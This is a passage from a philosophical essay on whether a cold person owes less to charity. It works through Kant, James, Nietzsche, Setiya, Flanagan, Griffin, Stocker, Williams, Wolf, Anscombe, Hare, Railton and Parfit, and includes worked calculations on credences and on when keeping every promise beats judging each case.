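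She seems to be right about this, and the point applies to Hume as well. It shows that Williams's argument does not rule out a Kantian account of reason, but it does not show that such an account is true. For that we still need an argument that reason itself requires Colin to help, and someone like Colin could reasonably reject steps in both Kant's argument and Smith's.

### Temperament and conviction

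The American philosopher and psychologist William James thought that temperament influences what people believe as well as what they do. In *Pragmatism* (1907), he described the history of philosophy as largely a clash of temperaments. He thought that philosophers give only impersonal reasons for their conclusions, although their temperament biases them more strongly than any of those reasons. He contrasted tender-minded people, who go by principles and tend to be idealistic, optimistic, religious and believers in free will, with tough-minded people, who go by facts and tend to be materialistic, pessimistic, irreligious and fatalistic. He thought that most people want something from both lists, and he admitted that such classifications were greatly oversimplified.

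James had already argued in an 1891 lecture, *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, that nobody can complete a system of ethics in advance of human experience. In his view, things are good or bad only because conscious beings desire or dislike them, and every demand that anyone makes creates some obligation to satisfy it. But the world cannot satisfy all these demands at once, and philosophers cannot rank them by consulting their own feelings, since even the best people are blind to much of what others value. James would prefer chaos to a world run by any one philosopher's rules, and Kant is one of his examples. He thinks the best we can do is to satisfy as many demands as possible while frustrating as few as possible. Societies find out by experiment which laws and customs do this, and the complaints of people who lose out show where they have gone wrong.

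This is less of a rejection of moral systems than it first appears. James expects us to learn from experience how to apply the principle of satisfying demands, but he states the principle itself in advance. The principle is close to utilitarianism, with the satisfaction of demands in place of happiness. It also fits badly with one of his own examples. He imagines that millions of people could be permanently happy on condition that one lost soul lived a life of lonely torture. He says we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to accept, but his principle seems to favour accepting because it counts demands.

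James's lecture gives Colin no excuse either. Temperament affects what people demand, but the demands of hungry strangers create an obligation for Colin whether or not he feels anything. James concedes only that a claim has no power over someone who feels no response to it. He suspects that everyone is capable of what he calls the strenuous mood, in which people accept present hardship for the sake of an ideal, though it is harder to rouse in some than in others.

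Friedrich Nietzsche's version is more hostile. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he says that every great philosophy so far has been its author's confession, a kind of unintentional memoir. He thinks philosophers pretend to have reached their views by cold logic when they are defending their wishes with reasons they found afterwards. In his view, a philosopher's morality shows especially clearly which drives dominate him. He suggests that Kant may be telling his readers that what deserves respect in him is his ability to obey, and that they should obey too.

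James and Nietzsche rely on their impressions of other philosophers, and an early attempt to be more systematic was not much better. Setiya's *Temperament* describes a 1937 essay in which Ledger Wood proposed tentative laws connecting personality with philosophy. One was that extroverts tend towards materialism and introverts towards idealism, the view that mind is more basic than matter. Spinoza and Hegel did not fit, and Wood argued that these exceptions proved the rule. Surveys that measure the traits and views of living philosophers are a better test. It is plausible that temperament has some influence, but it is harder to say what would follow from that.

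### Whether the influence of temperament discredits a moral view

Suppose that Wanda believes in a demanding duty to give partly because she is warm by temperament. To conclude from this that her belief is unjustified, we need a further premise, such as that no belief is justified if it depends partly on the believer's temperament. That premise is too strong, because it would rule out Colin's disbelief as well and, presumably, a critic's confidence in the premise itself. A temperament can also help someone find the truth, as when an anxious electrician checks the wiring twice. Wanda's temperament would count against her belief if she would have held it however bad the arguments were, or if her sympathy tends to mislead her about this kind of question. To find out whether either is true, we have to look at how her temperament affects her belief.

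Setiya starts from disagreements that persist after both sides have shared all their evidence and arguments. If I still think I am right and you are wrong, I need to explain the difference between us. I could say that you would agree with me if we talked for long enough, but I have no grounds for thinking so. I could say that I have an insight I can't put into words. Peter van Inwagen once suggested this about his disagreements with David Lewis, whom he admired and who understood all his arguments. Setiya objects that any evidence can be put into words. He concludes that the difference must lie in our prior probabilities, the basic standards of plausibility that each of us brings to any evidence. He thinks temperament helps to shape these, and says his own timidity makes him suspicious of revolutionary theories.

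Suppose that Wanda starts out 80% confident that comfortable people have a duty to give a tenth of their income, and Colin starts out 20% confident. They hear a new argument for the duty, and both think that an argument this good is three times as likely to turn up if the duty is real as if it is not. By the rules of probability, each should multiply their odds by three. Wanda's odds in favour of the duty rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92% confidence, and Colin's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. They have responded to the argument in the same way, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning, but Wanda believes in the duty and Colin still doubts it.

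If they then heard two more independent arguments of the same strength, Wanda would be at about 99% and Colin at about 87%. So different starting points need not matter for long if people keep getting new evidence and agree about how strong it is. In moral philosophy, people often get no new evidence and disagree about the strength of what they have. James said that temperament loads the evidence, which suggests that Colin might find the argument weaker than Wanda does. If he thought the argument was just as likely to turn up whether or not the duty was real, he would stay at 20%.

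According to Setiya, people whose priors fit reality badly are simply unlucky. He does not think this should make everyone a sceptic, because the claim that persistent disagreement rules out knowledge is itself persistently disputed. He also denies that some people's lack of good judgement shows that nobody has it. He concedes that his confidence in his own temperament could be wishful thinking.

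This is a good answer to the claim that temperament automatically discredits a belief, but it gives Wanda no reason to think that she, not Colin, is the lucky one, because Colin could repeat everything Setiya says. Disagreement from someone equally intelligent and informed may still be a reason for her to be less sure, even if it is not a reason to give up her view.

A recent defence of James tries to say more exactly what temperament may and may not do. Neil Williams, in *The Role of Temperament in Philosophical Inquiry*, takes a temperament to be a deep and unchosen disposition of a person's feelings. He considers three problems for the idea that it has a legitimate role in philosophy:

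- **Blocked inquiry.** If philosophers disagree because their temperaments differ, further argument seems pointless.
- **Arbitrary inquiry.** Whether a theory suits me has nothing to do with whether it is true.
- **Pre-established harmony.** To treat feelings as a guide to the truth, we seem to need the far-fetched assumption that nature has matched our feelings to the world.

His main answer is that a philosophical theory must agree with the facts and with logic, and must also give people a view of the world that they can live by. Temperament counts in judging whether a theory meets the second requirement, but it is never evidence that the theory is true. We have to accept a theory we dislike if the evidence clearly favours it. This deals with the arbitrariness and removes the need for any harmony between feelings and the world.

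Neil Williams also thinks that temperament can help people while they are still inquiring, by drawing their attention to evidence that others miss and giving them the confidence to pursue a risky idea. Wanda, for example, may notice what poverty does to people because their distress upsets her. People of any temperament can then check what she has noticed.

He argues that admitting the influence of temperament need not block inquiry, because people who admit it become less dogmatic and understand their opponents better. They can still look for inconsistencies, new evidence, or a theory that satisfies more kinds of people. He accepts that disagreement could be permanent if two theories fit all the evidence equally well and each suits a different temperament, but he expects this to be rare.

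It may be less rare in ethics, where no observation settles whether Colin must give a tenth. The two jobs are also harder to separate there. A critic who thinks that moral requirements must suit human beings will say that people's inability to live by a moral theory is evidence that it is false. Neil Williams lets people choose the theory that suits their temperament when the evidence is equal. This would allow Colin to choose the theory on which he keeps his £4,000, at the expense of people who had no part in the choice, whereas a choice between idealism and materialism seems harmless. James is stricter in his own lecture on ethics, where he tells moral philosophers to give their own ideals no special weight and to count the demands of everyone affected.

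## The view that moral requirements must fit human psychology

If nobody could live by a moral theory, many philosophers would take that as evidence that the theory is false. Some would say the same of a theory that only exceptional people could live by, or one that people could follow only by sacrificing their friendships or deepest commitments. Each of these objections needs its own argument to get from a fact about human beings to a conclusion about what morality requires.

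### Flanagan's minimal principle

Owen Flanagan makes the weakest demand in *Varieties of Moral Personality* (1991). Under his principle of minimal psychological realism, anyone who constructs a moral theory or puts forward a moral ideal should make sure that the character, decision-making and behaviour they prescribe are "possible, or are perceived to be possible, for creatures like us". Kauppinen (2007), in *Essays in Philosophical Moral Psychology*, gives two reasons for accepting something like this. Moral theories, unlike theories in biology, are supposed to help people decide what to do, and it is unfair to blame people for not doing the impossible.

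The principle applies to both thinking and motivation. For thinking, it rules out telling people to compare the results of every possible act before they choose. But as Kauppinen points out, nearly all act-consequentialists already accept this and offer their theory as a criterion of rightness, not a decision procedure.

Psychological egoism is the view that everything people do aims ultimately at their own good. If it were true, the principle would imply that morality cannot demand genuine concern for others, and Kauppinen thinks that Kantian ethics and theories of virtue would need radical revision. Consequentialists who judge acts only by their results would have less to revise, since a donor's motives don't affect how much food the donation buys.

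*The Complexities of Morality*, a review of Flanagan's book in First Things, calls the principle "at best minimally useful". The reviewer asks whether any moral teacher has ever conceded that his ideal struck everyone as impossible. The reviewer also objects that Christianity deliberately breaks the principle by telling people to be perfect while holding that nobody can be truly virtuous unaided. These objections are hard to combine, because if Christianity breaks the principle, then the principle does rule something out. Christians could also reply that perfection is possible with God's help.

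The complaint that the principle rules out very little seems mostly right. An impossible ideal would pass as long as people believed it was possible. Utilitarianism passes easily, since it only requires people to do the best act open to them. "Creatures like us" seems to mean human beings in general, some of whom have given away far more than a tenth of their income. If Colin says he cannot give £4,000, the principle does not support his claim.

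Psychological evidence counts more strongly against moral theories that themselves make psychological claims. Flanagan criticises Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who held that moral reasoning develops through a fixed sequence of stages, the same for everyone, towards a single ideal. Flanagan replies that moral problems are too varied, and call for too many different habits of thought and feeling, for one ideal competence to be believable. He concludes that there is no single best type of moral personality. One person might be better at comforting the bereaved and another at deciding fairly who should get a scarce medicine, but they can still owe the same amount to the poor.

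### Griffin on what normal people can do

James Griffin thinks that moral norms must fit ordinary agents, whose knowledge and will are limited. *Practical, modest morality* (1997), a Times Higher Education review of his book *Value Judgement*, describes the picture he rejects, in which philosophers work out pure moral ideals and legislators then adapt them to a messy world. Griffin denies that there is a separate domain of pure ideals. In his view, people hold ethical beliefs in order to decide how to live, so philosophers, like legislators, must consider from the start what people are capable of.

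Griffin later turned this into an argument against moral systems in general. Cokelet, in *What Can Philosophy Contribute to Ethics?*, a review of Griffin's 2015 book of that name, finds the argument hard to make out but reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. People ought to do only what they can do.
2. What people can do depends on the normal limits of human motivation and knowledge, as well as on physical limits.
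3. So no moral norm may demand what normal, unsaintly people cannot recognise or bring themselves to do.
4. Philosophers who build systems look for the principles that explain or justify moral beliefs, and many human limits will seem irrelevant to that task.
5. So their systems will inevitably make demands that normal people cannot follow.

Griffin discusses Father Kolbe, who sacrificed his life in Auschwitz. He accepts that Kolbe's act shows that a human being can make such a sacrifice, but denies that it shows that he himself or most people can. It may be like running a mile in under four minutes. Here Griffin goes beyond Flanagan, whose principle requires only that moral demands be possible for creatures like us.

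Some favouritism towards one's own family and projects has an impartial justification, as when a society works better if parents look after their own children. But Griffin thinks that morality must allow some of it simply because "one may not demand what human motivation cannot deliver". On torture, he thinks that the moral considerations support neither an absolute ban nor a general rule for exceptions. He proposes banning torture without exception while hoping that someone will break the ban, unasked, to avert a truly great catastrophe. He does not regard this policy as true or false, only as a sensible way to accommodate human limitations.

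Griffin's argument needs a premise beyond "ought implies can" even before it turns to moral systems. That principle excuses only people who are unable to do something. Kolbe was able to give up his life, so the principle leaves open that he had to. To show that no norm requires such heroism of anyone, Griffin would have to add something, perhaps that moral norms must be the same for everyone and so must be within most people's reach. This is reasonable to ask of laws, but it is a claim about what norms are for, and facts about ability do not establish it.

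Cokelet also objects to Griffin's strong reading of "can". Griffin defends it mainly by claiming that applying "ought" beyond normal human limits misuses the word. But people who have lived through terrible events sometimes say that they ought to have sacrificed themselves for others, and feel guilty that they did not. It is far from obvious that they are misusing the word. Even if they are, a philosopher could use "ought" in a revised sense and explain the revision. Normal limits may also change as people train their characters and improve their institutions, and experiments suggest that even small features of a situation affect who helps. David Estlund goes further and challenges the inference from human nature to moral requirements itself.

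Cokelet also doubts that system-builders have to ignore human limits. They can think about difficult cases, look for the principles behind particular judgements and try to make the whole coherent. He says Cheshire Calhoun does systematic work of this kind while paying close attention to ordinary practice. A theorist can include the limits of motivation among the premises of a system. Doing without systematic work would also be risky. A philosopher in a slave-owning society could have found slavery inconsistent with other things his neighbours believed, even if most of them could not have brought themselves to free anyone. It is unclear whether Griffin's principle would have allowed him to tell them that they ought to free their slaves.

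### What it costs to live by a theory

Much of what people call impossible in ethics is possible but requires great effort or sacrifice. Flanagan distinguishes natural limits on human psychology from social ones, and Kauppinen infers that an act can be easy in one culture and very hard for people who grew up in another. If Colin had grown up in a church where everyone gave a tenth of their income, he might do it now without much thought. To count such difficulties against a theory, a critic has to replace "ought implies can" with something like "ought implies can without excessive difficulty or sacrifice". A Kantian will answer that human weakness does not change what is wrong. Stocker, Williams and Wolf each describe something a person loses by living by a moral theory, but their arguments have different implications for whether the theory is true.

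The best-known example of a person damaged by his own theory comes from *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (Stocker, 1976; published in French as *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines*, 2008). You are in hospital, recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when a friend visits you again. You thank him warmly for coming all the way across town, and he protests that he is only doing his duty. You take this for modesty until, as you talk, you realise that he means it. He came because he thought he should, or perhaps because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up.

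Stocker thinks that a visit made to increase the general happiness leaves out the person being visited. Love and friendship require caring about a particular person for that person's own sake, but this visitor should be equally content to visit anyone else who would gain as much. Stocker makes the same point about egoists. People who act only for their own pleasure cannot have love, one of the greatest pleasures, because they do not act for the sake of the person they are supposed to love. The problem remains if we follow G. E. Moore and count friendship itself as a good. Someone who keeps up a friendship only for the sake of the good in it might as well go skiing when that would produce as much good.

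This is a strong argument against any theory on which friendship is a great good and people should always act on the theory's own reasons. Having those motives would deprive people of some of what the theory counts as good. But the theory could still be right about which acts are right. Stocker himself says that people can do many morally important things well, such as feeding the sick, whatever their motives. He also says that when affection wears thin in a family, duty can secure a minimum of what love normally provides. Rietti notes that Stocker is objecting to a pervasive split between people's motives and what justifies their actions, not to every attempt to correct their motives.

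Defenders of utilitarianism usually reply that people should act from affection and use the theory only from time to time, to judge their lives. Stocker anticipated this reply, and thinks that people who believe their love needs some further justification can keep loving only through something like self-deception. That seems exaggerated, since parents can believe that parental love is good because of what it does for children and still love their own children just as much.

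Williams accuses utilitarianism of attacking people's integrity, by which he means their wholeness rather than their honesty. In his half of *Utilitarianism*, he describes George, who can get a job making weapons of mass destruction. If George refuses, his family will be poor and the job will go to someone who will do more harm in it. Williams also describes Jim, who can save twenty villagers from being murdered only by killing one villager himself. Utilitarianism tells George to take the job and Jim to kill.

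Williams uses these stories to object to the way utilitarians reach their answers. Readers often treat them as counter-examples in which utilitarianism gives the wrong answer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is a mistake, because Williams supposes that the utilitarian is right about Jim. Utilitarians care only about which outcome is better, so what another man would do in the weapons job matters to George's decision in the same way as what George would do himself. George's own convictions count as a few satisfactions among millions. Williams thinks that a person's actions flow from the convictions and projects that his life is about. If George must drop his whenever doing so would produce a better outcome, he becomes "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available result.

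Adding George's distress to the sum would not help. Williams says that once George sees his convictions as a source of distress to weigh against other harms, the argument is already over. He also denies that anyone could step completely outside his own life and assess all his projects and attachments from no point of view. If he is right, and utilitarianism requires people to do this, then the theory does not make sense. That would be a better reason to think it false than its being unpleasant to live by.

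But a utilitarian does not have to ask anyone to set aside all their commitments at once. George can question his refusal to work on weapons while relying on other things he cares about, such as the people those weapons might kill. People often question their commitments in this way. A man who has devoted his life to keeping another race in subjection should give up that project, even though he identifies with it and might no longer feel like himself without it. So the depth of a conviction does not settle how much weight it deserves. Williams's argument works best against the idea that people should make every decision by impersonal calculation. It is less effective against the claim that results determine which decisions are right, particularly as he accepts the utilitarian's answer about Jim.

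Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, objects to moral perfection itself. Her moral saint is someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. She describes two kinds, which are roughly what Wanda and Colin would be if they were morally perfect. The Loving Saint finds happiness in the happiness of others and gladly gives up everything else. The Rational Saint wants what most people want but sacrifices it out of duty. Wolf would not wish to be either. She suspects that the Loving Saint, who gives up fishing trips and hot fudge sundaes so easily, has never really loved them. The Rational Saint can see what is enjoyable in life, but seems to suffer from self-hatred or a pathological fear of damnation. Both are too busy feeding the hungry to read Victorian novels or play the oboe, and neither can comfortably enjoy a cynical joke.

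A utilitarian could allow himself some hobbies because they refresh him for more good works. Wolf replies that he would still value them only as contributions to the general happiness, whereas other people love roses because they are beautiful. She also doesn't think a utilitarian can avoid the demand for sainthood by arguing that saints make the world gloomier, because the happiness lost when one person gives up the oboe is tiny compared with the good that person could do for the starving. She then considers a version of Kant's ethics that sets a limited list of duties and leaves people free once they have fulfilled them. This version produces no saints, but it implies that doing more is not morally better, which she finds perverse.

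Critics have questioned Wolf's portrait of the moral saint. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, says that real saints are not bland. He says many have offended people by being very truthful rather than very nice, and that they are more often exceptionally joyful than melancholy. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, considers the life of a living moral saint and finds that it is not so bad. These replies help to show that goodness can be attractive, but they are less effective against Wolf's point that some valuable things, such as excellence in an art, are worth pursuing for nonmoral reasons.

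Wolf says that the flaws of someone who follows a moral theory perfectly need not be flaws in the theory's moral content. She rejects the assumption that it is always better to be morally better. People can also assess a life by asking what kind of person it would be good to be, and she sees no reason why the moral assessment should always take priority. So utilitarianism could be true about morality even if her portrait of the saint is accurate.

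Near the end, however, she does draw a conclusion about moral theories. She argues that any plausible theory must allow that some good acts go beyond duty, because we have moral reasons to want people to live lives that are good in nonmoral ways. This does not quite follow, since a utilitarian could agree that the world is better with some oboists in it, encourage people to play, and still hold that each of them would do right to sell the oboe and feed someone.

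Shelly Kagan, in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), accepts that costs to the agent matter but denies that a cost by itself removes a moral requirement. Suppose that Colin may let a stranger die because saving her would cost him £4,000. If the cost alone explains this, it should also permit him to kill a stranger when that is the only way to avoid losing £4,000. Nearly everyone thinks that he must accept the loss instead. A defender of the argument from cost can reply that killing is worse than letting someone die. But then the size of the cost does not settle the matter, and the defender has to explain why the cost removes one duty and not the other.

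Kagan also points out that people are usually free to make the sacrifice if they want to. If the burden on Colin simply outweighed his reasons for giving, he would be acting against the balance of reasons whenever he gave, yet most people think he would be admirable. So the critic needs to explain how a burden can permit people to refuse a sacrifice without making it a mistake to accept it. Describing how much people suffer when they live by a theory does not explain this.

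### Anscombe's demand for a philosophy of psychology

Elizabeth Anscombe makes the strongest demand, because she wants a "philosophy of psychology" before anyone does moral philosophy. "It is not profitable for us at present to do moral philosophy", she wrote in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958). Sandis (2020), in *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe*, explains that she meant an investigation of concepts such as action, intention, motive, desire and pleasure. She was not asking for experiments. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on the Philosophy of Psychology as Propaedeutic to Moral Philosophy*, likewise argues that her project is not simply what people now call moral psychology.

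Anscombe's reason is that moral philosophers ought to be able to explain why an unjust person is a bad person. To do that, they need to know what kind of characteristic a virtue is and how it relates to the actions that display it. They then need to know what a human action is, and how its description depends on the intention and motive behind it. For example, whether Colin's standing order is an act of generosity or just a way to stop Wanda nagging him depends on why he set it up. Anscombe also thought that philosophers lacked an account of human flourishing.

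Anscombe also objected to the word "ought" in its special moral sense. She thought it was left over from a time when people understood ethics as a law given by God, and that without this background it has kept its force but lost its meaning, as if people went on calling each other criminals after abolishing the criminal law. If she is right, utilitarians and Kantians are both using a word they cannot explain, which is a much worse problem than demanding too much. Critics who say that morality "ought" not to be so demanding have the same problem. She proposed asking instead whether an act is, say, unjust or ungenerous.

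The best reply is that people can know some moral truths without a theory of virtue, just as they can know that someone is ill without a theory of health. Anscombe seems to agree in practice, since she held that certain acts are forbidden whatever their consequences without first having an account of flourishing. It is also hard to see how such an account could settle whether a flourishing person, who presumably cares about other people, gives away 10% of her income or 2%. Sandis notes the irony that Anscombe's article unintentionally helped to create virtue theory as one more position in ethics, and moral psychology as a separate and increasingly empirical subject.

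### Whether the cold giver owes less

These philosophers could all accept that Colin is cold, but they would disagree about why it matters. A Kantian sees his coldness as an obstacle he has to overcome, Griffin might see it as a limit on what anyone may demand of him, and a follower of Anscombe might see it as a defect. This fits Rietti's conclusion that the dispute is more about how much weight psychological facts deserve, and why, than about the facts themselves.

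Griffin's position could favour Colin, depending on whose limits count. If normal people's limits count, and normal people on £40,000 can give a tenth, Colin owes a tenth even if he is unusually cold. If his own limits count, he may owe less, but only if he cannot give and is not just reluctant. Wanda might then owe more than normal people, because she can bring herself to do more.

The argument from cost has an even odder result. Suppose that losing £4,000 makes Wanda and Colin each worse off by ten units of well-being, but Wanda gets six back from the pleasure of helping. Her net loss is four and Colin's is ten. If morality never required anyone to bear a net loss of more than eight, Wanda would have to give, but Colin would be excused because he doesn't care about the people who need the money. A critic can avoid this by counting only the money or opportunities lost, leaving out the satisfaction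 they get from giving. But then the loss is the same for both, and temperament no longer affects what they owe.

The worries about friendship, integrity and sainthood hardly apply to a gift of this size. Each of them would have £36,000 a year left, before tax, for novels, oboes and visits to friends. A friend in hospital would have good reason to complain if Colin visited from duty, but the strangers need his money rather than his affection, so it does not matter to them that he gives from duty. Stocker and others have considered whether impartial theories might suit institutions and large populations, with a more personal ethics for private life, though Rietti doubts that anyone can keep the two apart in practice. Colin's decision belongs to both, since he is choosing how to spend his own salary and his choice affects people he will never meet.

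## The view that ideal agents set the standard and ordinary people need simpler rules

Many consequentialists accept most of what their critics say about human limits, including that people calculate badly, deceive themselves, and need friends whom they love for their own sake. But they deny that these facts change what makes an act right. They keep a criterion of rightness that only an ideal agent could apply directly, and look for the rules and habits that will bring people like Wanda and Colin closest to meeting it.

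### Hare's archangel and prole

The English philosopher R. M. Hare developed the best-known version of this view. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare 1978) starts from an ordinary dilemma. Hare has promised his children a picnic on the river when an old friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges. He ought to keep his promise and show his friend round, but he cannot do both. Hare thinks people feel sure of both duties because their upbringing has given them simple principles, such as "keep your promises". He calls the use of these principles intuitive thinking. When two of them conflict, consulting intuition again will not help, because the question is which intuition to follow, so people need what he calls critical thinking, which considers the case in full detail.

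According to Hare, anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to make it about every exactly similar case, including imaginary cases in which he is one of the other people. So Hare has to find a judgement that he could accept as a disappointed child or a disappointed friend as well as in his own position. He argues that only a judgement that does the best for everyone overall will pass this test, so critical thinking leads to the same conclusions as act-utilitarianism. A critic could accept the test but doubt that it favours act-utilitarianism, since someone who imagined being each person in turn might care more about avoiding the worst position than about the total good.

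Hare then imagines two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. He sees all the consequences of every option at once, so he needs only critical thinking. The prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically and has to get his principles from other people. Hare holds that the right act is the one the archangel would choose, and that intuitive principles are a working approximation to it for those who cannot think like him.

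Hare says that everyone resembles both characters to some extent and at different times. Philosophy cannot settle when a person should think like an archangel, because that depends on her character and her ability to think. She has to know herself well enough to judge how far she can trust them. Temperament therefore affects how people should decide, but not what is right.

Hare objects to calling intuitive principles "rules of thumb". An engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt, but a well-brought-up person feels bad about breaking a moral principle even when she is right to break it. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. He is sure that he ought to lie to the guards, but he would feel guilty about it, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. People need these feelings because they tend to "cook" their calculations.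 For example, it is easy to believe that a convenient lie does a lot of good and little harm. Hare explains Williams's story about Jim and the villagers in a similar way. Decent people are horrified at the thought of killing one villager to save the rest, and a utilitarian should be glad that they are.

Hare adds that a Kantian could use the same two levels by choosing maxims that lead people to act nearly as an archangel would if he applied the categorical imperative directly to each case.

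### When a rule does better than judgement

A simple calculation shows why an agent who cares only about results might follow a rule. Suppose someone makes 100 promises, and keeping a promise counts as zero. Breaking the promise would produce a gain of 10 in 5 cases and a loss of 10 in the other 95.

An archangel breaks the 5 promises he should break and gains 50, while someone who keeps every promise gains nothing. A third person spots 80% of the real exceptions but wrongly sees an exception in 10% of the ordinary cases. She gains 40 from 4 justified breaches but loses 95 from an average of 9.5 mistaken ones, for a net loss of 55. She would do better to keep every promise, even though she recognises most of the exceptions.

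Let *f* be the error rate at which she does as well as the rule-keeper. Her mistakes then lose 95 × 10 × *f*, or 950*f*. This must equal 40, so *f* is about 4.2%. If she misjudges more than about one ordinary case in 24, she should keep every promise. Even someone who never missed a real exception would need an error rate below about 5.3% to do better than the rule-keeper.

Errors matter so much because most cases are ordinary. When this person thinks she has found an exception, she is right only 4 times in 13.5, or about 30% of the time, so her feeling that a case is different is poor evidence that it is.

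The result depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as their frequency, a point Railton (1984) makes about right acts in general in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. If each justified breach gained 100 instead of 10, the same fallible person would come out 305 ahead. With the original gains and losses, she could still do better than keeping every promise by breaking promises only when the case for doing so is blatant. If she spotted just 2 of the 5 exceptions but erred in only 1% of ordinary cases, she would gain 20 and lose 9.5. The calculation therefore supports firm principles with exceptions for obvious cases. Hare recommends something close to this and calls his intuitive principles overridable.

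| Way of deciding | Justified breaches | Mistaken breaches | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 5 | 0 | +50 |
| Keeping every promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judging each case (80% spotted, 10% error) | 4 | 9.5 | −55 |
| Breaking only in blatant cases (40% spotted, 1% error) | 2 | 0.95 | +10.5 |

Different people may need different rules. If Wanda spotted 80% of the exceptions and erred in only 2% of ordinary cases, she would gain 21 by using her judgement, while Colin, with an error rate of 10%, should keep every promise. But to know which rule to follow, they would have to know their error rates. Someone who persuades himself that convenient breaches are justified will probably also persuade himself that he rarely makes this mistake. That is a reason to teach people firm principles before they have anything to gain by breaking them.

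The calculation also leaves out the effect on other people. Hooker, in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, argues that people need firmer assurance that others will keep promises, and will not attack or rob them, than they would have if everyone decided case by case. They would lack this assurance even in a society of conscientious act-consequentialists. Breaking promises therefore has a further bad effect that one person's record does not show.

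### Railton's two husbands

Promises are a fairly easy case for this strategy, because most people care little why someone repays a loan. Love is a harder case. Railton describes John, who looks after his wife, Anne, with great care. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. Anne might be hurt to hear this. Like Stocker's hospital visitor, John seems to give reasons that leave out the person he is helping.

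Juan is equally devoted to his wife, Linda, but he explains this by saying that he loves her and that doing things for her means a lot to him. He gives a more general defence only when his friend asks about the needier people he could help. He says that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was most in need. He adds that people cannot always put their families first.

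To explain the difference, Railton draws much the same distinction as Bales. Subjective consequentialism is a decision procedure under which people should always try to work out which act would do the most good, while objective consequentialism is only a criterion of rightness. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist tries to lead a life that meets the objective standard but is not committed to any particular method of deciding. Juan seems to be one. He does not usually act in order to do what is right, but he would try to change his way of life if he came to think it morally indefensible.

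This need not involve the self-deception that Stocker suspected. Railton compares Juan to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach tells him to care more about the play itself, and he learns to do so and wins more often. He would have given up the attempt if it had not helped him win, and he has no need to hide that aim from himself.

Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she sounds depressed, so he pays for an extra trip, though he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that Juan acts wrongly. But to be someone who would send the money, Juan might have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then become more cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life. So Juan may be right to have a character that leads him to act wrongly on this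 occasion.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that Railton mistakes the source of the problem. In their view, relationships differ not only in people's motives but also in the conditions that govern them. Juan may act from love, but he will continue the relationship only if it passes a consequentialist test, and Linda might mind that as much as Anne minded John's explanation.

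Railton answers that almost every commitment is conditional on something, and that "contingency is not expendability". People often make love conditional on the other person's character or on their own moral convictions, so a critic must show that Juan's particular condition would damage the marriage. I think this answer works if Juan would leave Linda only when staying made his whole life indefensible, but not if he would leave whenever another way of life promised slightly more good. Nobody could rely on a husband like that, however warm his motives. A consequentialist can therefore agree with Cocking and Oakley about how people should treat their friends, and advise Juan not to keep reassessing his marriage.

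*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes another reply, the subsumption strategy, on which a good utilitarian can care directly about particular people. If wanting everyone to do well consists in wanting Linda, Anne and each other person to do well, then nobody is just a means to an abstract total. This answers the complaint that utilitarians care about welfare instead of people. But it does not explain why Juan should care more about Linda than about a stranger, so he still needs Railton's account of why partial love does good.

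### Self-effacing theories and hidden truths

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asks what would follow if belief in consequentialism itself had bad results. He thinks the world would probably be worse if everyone were a pure do-gooder, his term for someone who always tries to do the most good. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the wish to work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. They would also deceive themselves, since someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best. It is therefore better for people to have a strong disposition not to kill, which gives way only when they believe that killing would make things very much better.

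A critic might say that consequentialism then defeats itself. Parfit replies that it would do so only if it required people to be pure do-gooders, and it does not. It implies that people should have whatever motives would make things go best. If these motives included belief in some other moral theory, consequentialists ought to stop believing in consequentialism. The theory would then be self-effacing, but not false. Parfit imagines that Satan makes belief in the best moral theory, whatever it is, produce bad results by that theory's own standard. This would give people a reason not to believe the theory, but it would not be evidence against it.

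Parfit also thinks that consequentialism may require him to avoid close personal ties and give away almost all his income. Few people are pure do-gooders, so one more might do a great deal of good, even though the world would be worse if everyone lived like that. The value of ordinary love therefore does not by itself excuse any particular person from becoming something like one of Wolf's saints.

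Parfit gives an example that resembles Juan's trip. Clare gives her child some benefit when she could have given a much greater one to a stranger. She believes that she is acting wrongly, but she acts from a love that it would be wrong to destroy in herself. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. He argues that acting on this love can be wrong even if Clare ought to have it. To show this, he imagines that an enemy will kill Parfit's children unless Parfit lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. Parfit ought to agree, although he knows that the enemy will later use the film to threaten his career and that he will give in and help with minor crimes. He would still act wrongly each time he helped with a crime to save his career.

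If most people would do better to believe something other than the true moral theory, the few who know it might have to keep it from the rest. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted this, and thought that the case for secrecy should probably be kept secret too. Williams called such a view "Government House" consequentialism, because it treats most people like the natives in a colony. Critics often say that a true moral theory must be one that everyone could openly accept. Railton replies that this requirement begs the question, since it exempts teaching and spreading a theory from being judged by their results.

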